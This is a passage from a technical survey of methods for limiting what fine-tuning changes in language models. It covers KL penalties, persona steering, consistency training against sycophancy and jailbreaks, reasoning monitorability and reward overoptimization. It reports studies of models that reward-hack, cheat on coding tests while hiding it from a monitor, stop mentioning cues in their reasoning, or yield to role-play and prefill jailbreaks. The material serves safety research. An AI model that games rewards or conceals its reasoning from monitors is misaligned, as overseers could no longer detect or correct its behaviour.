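Each row is a single run. On the legal data, the paper lists two results for the same KL setting, 2.21% and 2.96%, so differences of less than one percentage point probably mean little.

A developer who does not want the model to give bad medical advice will welcome a fall in the last column. But the fall also shows that the intervention interferes with what the model learns from its training data, which would be a problem for a customer whose data are harmless.

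The last row shows that the two sets overlap, since some model gives bad medical advice as often as the training data requires and behaves well almost everywhere else. The losses under KL and persona steering therefore come from those methods and are not an unavoidable result of preventing general misalignment.

To select the data, Kaczér and colleagues scored question–answer pairs from a general dataset by

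(average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + a small constant).

The score is high for answers that are likely under an aligned model and unlikely under misaligned models. The misaligned models were trained on the other harmful datasets, so the method did not require knowing the new dataset in advance. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed them and added other high-scoring answers equal to 5% of the training data.

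This method acts on outputs, since the loss on the added examples depends only on token probabilities, but it does so on prompts outside the task, whereas the KL penalty acts only on the task's prompts. It did best overall, cutting general misalignment by 94.3% on average across the four datasets while the models learned the narrow tasks almost as well as without it, or better. Persona steering cut general misalignment slightly more, by 96.6%, but usually weakened the narrow behavior. In the larger model, adding 5% was less effective, reducing general misalignment on the medical data from 35.42% to 7.89%, while adding 50% reduced it to 0.42%.

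### The effect of strength

The comparison also depends on how strongly developers apply each method. These are further single runs with the smaller model on the medical data.

| Method and strength | Misaligned, general | Misaligned, medical |
|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| KL, λ = 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| Steering, α = 1.5 | 1.46% | 49.53% |
| Steering, α = 3 | 0.54% | 41.87% |
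| Steering, α = 5 | 0.17% | 29.67% |

At about 1.5% general misalignment, steering preserves much more of the narrow task than KL does. It has no such advantage on the legal data, where both methods reduce the narrow behavior from 22.7% to about 9% at about 3% general misalignment. On the code data, steering at full strength preserves nearly all of the narrow behavior. Perhaps the "evil" direction contributes more to harmful legal advice than to insecure code, so that steering supplies part of the legal task along with the unwanted trait. The effect can be much larger in a bigger model. In the model with 32 billion weights, steering reduced misaligned medical answers from 64.33% to 3.20%.

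LDIFS had almost no effect at any of the five penalty weights tested, from 0.01 to 1. General misalignment on the medical data stayed between 20.21% and 21.67%, and the model learned the narrow task as well as it did without the penalty. The penalty was probably too weak to restrict anything, so these runs don't show whether a model could learn the task while staying close to the reference activations.

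### Harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also wrote an arithmetic task that contradicts what the model had already learned. The operators have their usual meanings in tier 0, but in tier 1, + means multiply and × means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 becomes 8 + 2 − 2 = 8. A second test used questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that probably made up little of the model's training data. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer.

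| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| No intervention | 37.00% | 30.00% | 41.60% |
| KL penalty | 48.20% | 0.00% | 44.55% |
| LDIFS | 36.00% | 29.40% | 39.45% |
| Persona steering | 36.80% | 34.88% | 48.80% |
| Interleaving, selected data | 37.10% | 36.14% | 40.30% |

These are also single runs, but Kaczér and colleagues repeated the Faroese test five times for persona steering, which averaged 48.9% against 40.7% without intervention. They don't know why it helps, but suggest it may prevent overfitting. In two harder versions of the arithmetic, which change the meanings of all four operators, the KL model again scored no better than the untrained one.

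The KL penalty's optimum suggests that a model can learn swapped arithmetic under the penalty, although this run did not produce one that had. If the data always continue with a certain token and the divergence takes the reference model first, the earlier formula, (d + λ·π0)/(1 + λ), gives that token a probability of at least 91% at λ = 0.1, the weight used here, however low its probability under the reference model. With the models in the other order, a token with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model still gets about 68%. An answer that needs ten such tokens, each at 91%, would be right 39% of the time. So a model that does swapped arithmetic should score well under this penalty. The run may have been too short to reach such a model, or the program may have scaled the penalty so that it was stronger than its nominal weight. More runs at several weights would help to settle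 this.

The same formula shows when a KL penalty blocks a task. If the reference model is the first argument of the KL divergence, the correct token remains the most likely one unless the reference model gives some other token a probability more than 1/λ higher than the correct token's. At λ = 5, a lead of more than 20 percentage points blocks the task, while at λ = 1 or below no lead is large enough.

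The untrained model also scored zero on the Faroese test, so a low starting score does not by itself predict a conflict. The answers in that test are excerpts from the passage, so the reference model may already have given the right words a fair probability while phrasing its answers differently. In swapped arithmetic, the reference model probably gives a different number high probability. A KL penalty increases with changes in probability, and swapped arithmetic requires larger changes. Measuring the probability the reference model gave the correct answers in each test would show whether this explains the difference.

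### When the model writes its own training answers

The results look different in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on 1,000 school mathematics problems, using GRPO. The figures are averages over three runs, each tested on 100 held-out problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| GRPO, no constraint | 90.66% |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 87.66% |
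| GRPO, persona steering with α = 1 | 66.00% |
| GRPO, persona steering with α = 5 | 38.33% |
| GRPO, inoculation prompting | 91.00% |
| GRPO, interleaving (5%) | 91.30% |

The KL penalty at this weight lowered accuracy by about as much as accuracy varied between runs. Accuracy fell to 78.3% at β = 0.3 and to 61.3% at β = 1.

Persona steering does not restrict the weights, so weights that solve the problems still exist, but training did not reach them. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset supplies the correct answers whatever the added vector does to the model, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce them with the vector in place. During training, the steered models got 0% of problems right at α = 1 and 10.7% at α = 5, so there were few or no correct answers to reward. The inoculated model was also instructed to be evil, yet it learned normally, so the damage may come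 from the shift in activations and have little to do with the evil character.

*VSPO* (2026) combines steering with reinforcement learning in another way. It uses steering to make the sampled answers differ in the behavior of interest, then uses GRPO to train the model on those differences.

### A free band around the reference model

A developer who knows which trait to prevent can leave training unconstrained until that trait starts to change. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tried this on a case where filtering the data does not help. They told a teacher model to be malicious, or to love a certain animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any visible traces of the instruction and trained a student model on 10,000 sequences. The student often acquired the teacher's trait although it saw only numbers, an effect called subliminal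 learning.

Their method, corridor regularization, tracks the trait with a fixed set of questions. Each question has prepared answers, some that express the trait and some neutral ones that do not. The program computes the student's average log-probability per token for each answer, then subtracts the neutral answers' average from the trait answers' average for each question. The weighted sum of these differences is the trait score, and the drift δ is the change in that score since the start of training. Liu and colleagues set the weights before training by comparing the base model's log-probabilities under trait instructions and under neutral ones.

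The loss is

L = L_CE + λ·[max(0, δ − h)² + max(0, −h − δ)²].

The penalty is zero within the band from −h to h, and training proceeds as usual there. Liu and colleagues set h to one standard error of the base model's value across the questions, used λ = 0.05, and updated δ every five steps. If h were 0.1, a drift of 0.05 would incur no penalty. Ordinary training on the malicious teacher's numbers ended at a drift of 1.6, which would incur a penalty of 0.05 × (1.6 − 0.1)², or about 0.11.

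Corridor regularization is an output-level regularizer, because the program computes δ from log-probabilities alone and never reads an activation. Liu and colleagues interpret δ as movement along an internal direction, but it is an estimate of the internal state from the output. The estimate relies on the assumption that instructions affect log-probabilities through only a few internal coordinates. In eight combinations of model and trait, three coordinates accounted for 72.5% to 90.3% of the variation left after removing what neutral instructions have in common.

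The next table compares the corridor to KL penalties of increasing weight, for Qwen2.5-7B and the malicious teacher. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Malicious responses | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 29.55% | – |
| Corridor | 6.45% | 0.0 points |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.29% | −0.7 points |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.06% | −3.5 points |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.87% | −8.8 points |
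| KL, λ = 5 | 3.57% | −12.3 points |

The rates of malicious responses vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 points for both the corridor and KL at λ = 2. The difference in accuracy is much clearer. To learn the sequences, the student must change its probabilities for the next number. The KL penalty resists every such change, while the corridor resists only changes in the answers to the fixed questions, which the task does not involve.

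The setup of this comparison favors the corridor in two ways. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on the training sequences, so the task is close to memorization, and a KL penalty is especially unsuitable for that. They also kept each KL weight constant. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead lets the KL weight decay during training, and studies how its timing and strength affect the balance between learning the task and suppressing the trait.

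The corridor did not preserve accuracy in every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced a preference for owls from 17.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points. For four other animals, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points, even though the student had hardly acquired the preference without the corridor.

It is also unclear how precisely the tracked direction has to match the trait. In another test on Qwen, ordinary training produced an owl preference of 15.4%, and the corridor reduced it to 2.0%. Constraining a random perpendicular direction left it at 13.0%. But constraining a direction built from the same questions with shuffled animal labels reduced it to 2.6%, even though the model still drifted considerably along the original direction. The fixed questions may therefore protect the model partly in ways that drift along one direction doesn't measure.

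### Correcting each training step

Developers can also enforce a limit by changing the training updates, much as a safety filter changes a controller's input. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this approach that predicts the drift after the next update and corrects the update if the drift would leave the band. The final drift stayed within the band in all 30 runs.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a control barrier function to the weights. Their safe set contains models whose loss on safe answers has risen by more than 0.1 for at most 5% of the safety examples. The program replaces this count with a smooth, more cautious measure g, which is zero or less in the safe set. The reference model is inside the set, so training starts from a feasible point. At each step, the program takes the direction d that would lower the task loss and changes it as little as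 possible to satisfy

∇g·d ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive number that the developers choose.

Suppose the model is at the boundary, where g = 0, and the task update is (2, 0). If ∇g = (1, 1), the corrected step is (1, −1), which follows the boundary and still makes progress on the task. If ∇g = (1, 0), the corrected step is (0, 0) and training stops. The model can therefore keep improving at the task unless the task update points in exactly the same direction as ∇g. However, training can stop at a boundary even when a better model exists elsewhere in the safe set.

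The barrier guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but the program estimates both from small batches. The model can therefore leave the set, so Entesari and Fazlyab add a margin to make this less likely. When half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, their method outperformed earlier defenses on three tasks.

### What predicts a conflict

The experiments suggest that a constraint is more likely to conflict with learning the task when the constraint is broad and the task lies far from the reference model. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared a KL penalty restricted to 50 safety tokens with Constrained SFT, an earlier method that limits how far fine-tuning can move a model from its starting point. The table gives task accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

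| Task | Before | No constraint | Constrained SFT | Penalty on 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 83.2% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Sentiment | 87.2% | 95.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| School mathematics | 56.6% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |

Constrained SFT limits learning more when the model has more to learn. It prevented the whole gain in mathematics in one case, but did not reduce the gain on Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 73.4% and gained only about two points from ordinary fine-tuning. The gain in score is only a rough measure of how much a model had to learn, though, as the Faroese test showed. On Qwen, the penalty on 50 tokens reduced the mathematics gain by less than one point and left the model safer than Constrained SFT did.

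Distance from the starting model is also why some developers omit the KL penalty when they train models to reason at length. *DAPO* (2025) omits it on the grounds that this training moves the model far from where it started.

The direction of a constraint also matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits only the size of a change. A constraint on one direction should interfere little with learning if the task doesn't need that direction. The corridor on Qwen and persona steering both fit this prediction. Persona steering left swapped arithmetic intact but removed most of the bad legal advice. *BLOCK-EM* also found a better balance by penalizing selected latents than by using a KL penalty. Tang and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they increased the strength of persona steering, even where refusals changed a lot. A stable score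 on general knowledge therefore doesn't show that a constraint affects only its target.

Breadth, distance and direction do not explain why the corridor reduced accuracy on Llama, where the constraint was narrow and the task was the same as on Qwen. They also do not predict the collapse of persona steering in reinforcement learning, where the model could already solve two-thirds of the problems and the vector had no obvious connection with mathematics. A developer can check for this kind of failure before a long reinforcement learning run by measuring how often the model still answers correctly with the intervention in place.

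## Does matching activations work better than matching responses?

Kaczér and colleagues compared two methods with different targets. The KL penalty held all outputs near a reference model, while persona steering opposed a single trait. Irpan, Turner and colleagues gave an output-level method and an activation-level method the same goal in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

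A model may answer a plain prompt well but answer badly when someone adds a misleading cue. If a user mentions liking answer A, the model becomes more likely to choose A even when A is wrong, a tendency to agree with the user called sycophancy. A jailbreak can work similarly, for example by placing a harmful request inside an instruction to play a character who never refuses. In both cases, Irpan and colleagues wanted the model to treat the prompt with the added text as it would treat the prompt without it.

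### Two losses for one goal

Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches responses. The model first answers each clean prompt. Training then makes the same answer y more likely after the wrapped prompt by minimizing

−ln π(y | wrapped prompt).

Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches residual stream vectors by minimizing

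average of ‖x(θ, wrapped prompt) − x(θ0, clean prompt)‖²

over layers and matching tokens. Here θ0 again stands for the original weights. LDIFS uses the same squared distance, but it compares two models on one text, whereas this loss also compares two prompts.

To test whether matching activations could help at all, they first ran Gemma 2 2B on a clean prompt, stored its activations, and wrote them over the activations for the wrapped prompt at every layer and every prompt token. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting layer 20 alone raised the rate to only 65%.

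The model's behavior diverged when the researchers tried to match every token, so they matched only the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. This run includes the whole question if the cue comes first, but little more than the end-of-prompt marker if a jailbreak adds text after the request.

With this restriction, even a perfect match guarantees clean probabilities only for the first token of the answer, because the vector at the last prompt token determines them. From the second token on, attention can still use the vectors at the cue, which the loss does not constrain.

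### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and the 2025 commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion on MMLU questions.

| Model | Before | Activation matching | Response matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
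| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Matching activations and matching responses worked almost equally well. Both kept accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions within 2.5 points of its original level. On Gemma 2 2B, activation matching achieved less than half the gain from overwriting the activations, perhaps partly because it covered fewer tokens.

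The methods differ much more on jailbreaks. The next table gives averages over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, all for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Response matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Response matching stops far more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues chose each method's best run by a score that combines safety and helpfulness, so the methods are not compared at equal helpfulness. Some milder response-matching runs lost less helpfulness but also improved safety less. Activation matching also did poorly at stopping attacks in its other runs on this model. The difference in helpfulness is less certain than the difference in safety because it was measured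 on only 191 harmless prompts.

Activation matching worked better on Gemma 2 27B than on the newer Gemma 3 27B. On ClearHarm, one of the two attack sets, it reduced the attack success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% on Gemma 2, with no loss of helpfulness, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% on Gemma 3.

Adding activation matching to response matching had almost no effect. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the activation term, which had a weight of 0.0001 when used alone, was too weak relative to the response-matching loss. The combination might do better with different weights.

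Activation matching proved trainable but did not work much better than response matching. It had been expected either to be too hard to train or to work much better, because it constrains the computation more directly.

### Different changes behind similar behavior

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with each method and recorded both the response loss and the activation loss in each run. Response matching moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and activation matching hardly reduced the response loss. Yet the two trained models resisted suggestions about equally often.

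The network with output y = h1 + h2 shows how this can happen. Suppose a clean prompt gives activations (1, 0), so the output is 1, and a cue adds 1 to h1, so the activations become (2, 0) and the output 2. Activation matching brings the activations back to (1, 0), while response matching only requires an output of 1. If training can change only h2, response matching ends at (2, −1), which gives the right output but increases the distance from the clean activations from 1 to 1.41. The cue still changes h1, and h2 cancels the effect on the output, much as the controller's input canceled x2's effect. The cue can still influence any other part of the network that takes h1 as input.

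Activation matching might leave the response loss high because that loss measures the probability of one exact wording, while the sycophancy test counts only which option the model picks. The wording of Gemini 2.5 Flash's jailbreak answers, for example, differed between the two methods. The model tended to refuse outright after response matching, but after activation matching it more often played the requested character while withholding the dangerous information.

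In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern of losses on Gemma 3 4B. They also measured how each kind of training shifted the activations on average. Three methods that match internal quantities (the residual stream, the attention patterns and the MLP activations) produced similar shifts at a middle layer, with cosine similarities of about 0.75. The shift from response matching was nearly perpendicular to all three.

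Gautam and colleagues found that activation matching worked much better than response matching on Gemma 3 4B. A cue suggesting an answer initially raised the chance of that answer by 52.0 percentage points. Activation matching reduced this effect to 0.1 points, while response matching left it at 52.4. Irpan and colleagues improved the same model by 12 points with response matching, so Gautam and colleagues' response-matching training may have been too gentle. Activation matching had no such advantage on a set of opinion questions from Anthropic, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The average over five models fell from 90% to 80% with activation matching and to 78% with response matching.

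### When the clean prompt offers nothing to match

In a prefill attack, which Sheshadri and colleagues also tested, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Attention reads only earlier tokens, so the attack doesn't change the activations for the prompt. A loss that compares those activations with and without the attack is therefore already zero and provides no training signal.

Gautam and colleagues observed roughly this on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled by 52 percentage points before training, by 50 after activation matching, and by 0 after response matching. (On Gemma 3 27B, activation matching made the attack much stronger, which a loss near zero does not explain.)

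In long conversations, some Gemma models produce text that resembles distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues rejected every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns and had another model score the frustration expressed in its answers from 0 to 10. The table shows how often the last answer scored 5 or more.

| Training | Open-ended requests | Math puzzles |
|---|---|---|
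| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| Activation matching | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Response matching | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Here the clean prompt is the original question alone. The rejected answers and the rejections have no counterpart in it, so it is unclear what their activations should match. Response matching avoids this problem because it only needs a calm answer to copy.

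However, training on the calm answers had a side effect that Gautam and colleagues did not intend. When they put facts about a figure such as Hitler after a question, the response-matched model took on the figure's views much more readily. Its average alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100, while activation matching left the score at 77.2.

Both methods also assume that the model behaves well on clean prompts, and Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples where it did. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied both methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Each entry in the table is the average change in misbehavior over 20 runs, in percentage points. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

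| Fault | Activation matching | Response matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on accidental clues | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The sycophantic models often agreed with false claims even on clean prompts, and both methods then copied that behavior to other prompts. Sycophancy rose less consistently under response matching, where it fell in 7 of 20 runs. For three of the four faults, both methods changed the fault in the same direction on average. The model's behavior on the clean prompt may therefore matter more than whether training matches its activations or its responses.

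### Matching only how often a behavior occurs

Response matching constrains more of the answer than its purpose requires. Clean answers never mention a cue, because the clean prompt contains none, so a model that copies them also learns not to mention cues. This is harmless if the cue no longer influences the model, but otherwise someone reading the model's reasoning loses a warning that the cue is affecting it.

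Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, constrain only the rate of a chosen behavior. Their program samples 128 answers to each version of a question. Let p be the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, and p0 the share that happen to pick the same option when it is absent. Each answer to the cued version earns the reward

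r = −(p − p0)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it does not. With p = 0.4 and p0 = 0.05, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.21 and any other answer earns 0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as p approaches p0. Nothing else in the answer affects the reward. The target can also be an average rate over several versions, so developers can use the method when no clean version exists.

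Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option, then tested them with six kinds of cue on much harder questions. Both rate matching and response matching made the models follow the kind of cue used in training less often, and response matching had the larger effect. Averaged over the other five kinds of cue, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only rate matching helped on GPT-OSS-20B. This was mainly because response matching made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to defend a wrong answer that the experimenters had presented as its own.

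Imran and colleagues also checked how often the models mentioned the cue when adding it had switched their answer to the suggested option. After response matching, both models mentioned the training cue much less often, and the same was true on average for cues absent from training. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop, because mentions stayed near their original rate when the researchers gave the model clean prompts on both sides of the comparison. Rate matching significantly reduced mentions in only one case, the training cue on GPT-OSS-20B. On that model, it increased mentions of the other cues on average.

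These measurements have some weaknesses. Imran and colleagues sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so some switches happened by chance. Training also changes which questions count as switches, so the mentions before and after training come from partly different questions. Rate matching also needs more computation. Its 64 questions required 16,384 sampled answers, whereas response matching used 4,096 training examples.

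Imran and colleagues argue that activation matching also discourages a model from mentioning cues, but they did not test this claim. The argument is less direct than for response matching because the activation loss is computed only on prompt tokens, not on what the model writes. Activation matching could still discourage mentions if the model needs the altered activations to notice the cue. Testing this would require only adding activation matching to the same experiment.

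### Written reasoning as both output and state

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have people or other models monitor it for signs of misbehavior. This reasoning is an output, but it is also part of the model's state because the model reads it back while writing the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, treat it as an intermediate representation, like an activation, that training shapes to produce good answers and that happens to be readable.

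The prompt and the reasoning together determine the probability of every possible answer, but a monitor can have all of this text and still not know which parts of it influenced the answer. If the model follows a cue in the prompt that the reasoning never mentions, the monitor sees only a plausible argument for the wrong option.

A constraint on final answers does not stop training from changing how those answers depend on the model's reasoning. Suppose a model writes reasoning A or reasoning B equally often, and always answers yes after A and no after B. If training reverses this pattern, the model still answers yes half the time, so a KL penalty on the overall distribution of answers would be zero even though each piece of reasoning now leads to the opposite answer.

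Anwar and colleagues therefore constrain the probabilities of the answer given the reasoning. This penalizes such a private code but still lets the model change which reasoning it writes. Under this constraint, they reward reasoning that makes the model's own answer more predictable. For a one-token answer, the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability after the reasoning that preceded it, minus the logarithm of its average probability after all the reasoning sampled for that prompt. If there are two samples, and the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other, the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47.

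The experiment used a Qwen2.5 model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding the cheating from a monitor. The model wrote code that passed the tests it could see but failed others.

| Training | Solutions that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
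| Reward and constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The constraint made the monitor's alarms much more reliable and preserved more correct solutions, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. The training used no feedback from a monitor, so the model had no specific monitor to learn to evade.

### How training on answers changes the reasoning

Even if developers score only the final answer, training can change the reasoning before it. Imran and colleagues summarize two ways this can happen, which Drori and colleagues described in 2025. The first is generalization. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may also write reasoning that looks safer.

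The second arises because the model writes its answer after its reasoning. Suppose a model admits to a shortcut in half of its reasoning traces. The scorer accepts 60% of the answers that follow an admission and 90% of the rest. If an acceptable answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.75. Reasoning with an admission earns 0.15 less than average, and reasoning without one earns 0.15 more. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of every token the model wrote, so admissions become rarer even though no one scored the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that a model penalized for mentioning cheating in its answers may stop discussing it in its reasoning and continue to cheat.

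Rate matching also scores only answers, so either process could have made GPT-OSS-20B mention the training cue less.

Training on answers does not always make reasoning less informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check and found that the effect depended on the training data. Instruction-following data often produced the most informative reasoning. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions made its reasoning slightly less informative on science and much less so on code.

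Developers of the strongest models can't assume that a model's reasoning will remain useful evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make it possible to catch misbehavior. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

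## Does the constraint still hold when training continues?

A model's written reasoning can become poor evidence once training shapes it, and the same can happen to any measure that training acts on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes this principle, Goodhart's law, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A measure usually covers only part of what people care about, which leaves an optimizer free to change the rest. Suppose an answer of limited length divides its space between completeness, a, and accuracy, b, with a + b ≤ 10 and neither below zero. Its quality is √a + √b, but the developer measures only a. Training starts at a = b = 1, with a quality of 2. It can raise a to 9 without changing b, which doubles the quality to 4. After that, a can rise only if b falls. At a = 10 and b = 0, the measure is at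 its highest, but the quality has dropped to about 3.2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). If a measure rises with every attribute it counts but omits others, and the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and gives conditions under which even an agent that values all the right attributes can prefer a catastrophic outcome.

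### Output penalties and flawed rewards

When developers train on human feedback, the measure is the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues studied how closely true quality follows this score. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and optimized language models to score well on the smaller models.

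The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. In one method, best-of-n sampling, the program writes n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The gold score then followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score is 0.8 at 1 nat, peaks at 1.25 at 6.25 nats, and is back at zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

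Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the model settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

The best place to stop depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that training can then raise the average true reward by at most

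σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 0.01, a divergence above 8.7 nats adds nothing to this limit with 300,000 comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise that figure only to 11.0 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion weights. When the comparisons contained no noise, the score closely followed √(ln M), although ln M fit almost as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, so they have not yet tested the formula on a model whose weights change.

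Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

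### Rare but enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty can limit the damage from a flawed reward depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the reference model produces answers whose error exceeds x with probability 1/x². A model can gain at least 10 points of reward by producing such answers with probability 10/x instead. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, both for this error and for a light-tailed error that exceeds x with probability e^(−x).

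| Size of error (x) | Required frequency | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000017 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can earn the same extra reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and its true value may not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist for any heavy-tailed error, though training may not find them. They also prove that the best model's true value grows without bound as developers weaken the penalty, provided that the error is independent of the true value, both are light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

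Kwa and colleagues examined two small reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging for KL penalties, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and true value are independent in practice, and future rewards may have heavier tails. A reward with an upper limit would rule out this particular failure.

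Another remedy is to penalize a different divergence. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) builds on a result by Huang and colleagues, who showed that a penalty on the χ² divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. The χ² divergence is the sum of π(y|x)²/π0(y|x) over all answers, minus one, so it increases far more than KL when a very rare answer becomes common. For the heavy tail in the table, it is about 100 in every row. But it would also shrink toward zero if the error exceeded x with probability 1/x^1.5.

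### When the penalty is gone

A penalty restricts training only while it is part of the loss. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what a model retains after it has learned to match safe outputs almost perfectly. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's token probabilities in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. They did the same with a randomly initialized model.

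All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. But when Lee and colleagues trained each of them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. They got the same result with a model that had learned all four arithmetic operations and was then trained to match the outputs of one that had not learned to multiply or divide. If we take the weights as the state, these models had different internal states even though their outputs were nearly the same.

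Models also relearned quickly after Lee and colleagues used an unlearning method that acts on activations. The method pushes the activations for unwanted text toward a random direction and keeps the rest close to the originals. Training a new network, or a partly randomized copy, on the suppressed model's outputs slowed relearning, because this discards much of what the old weights contained. These experiments removed abilities from very small models, so we can't infer from them how fast emergent misalignment would return in a large one.

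### Blocking 20 latents

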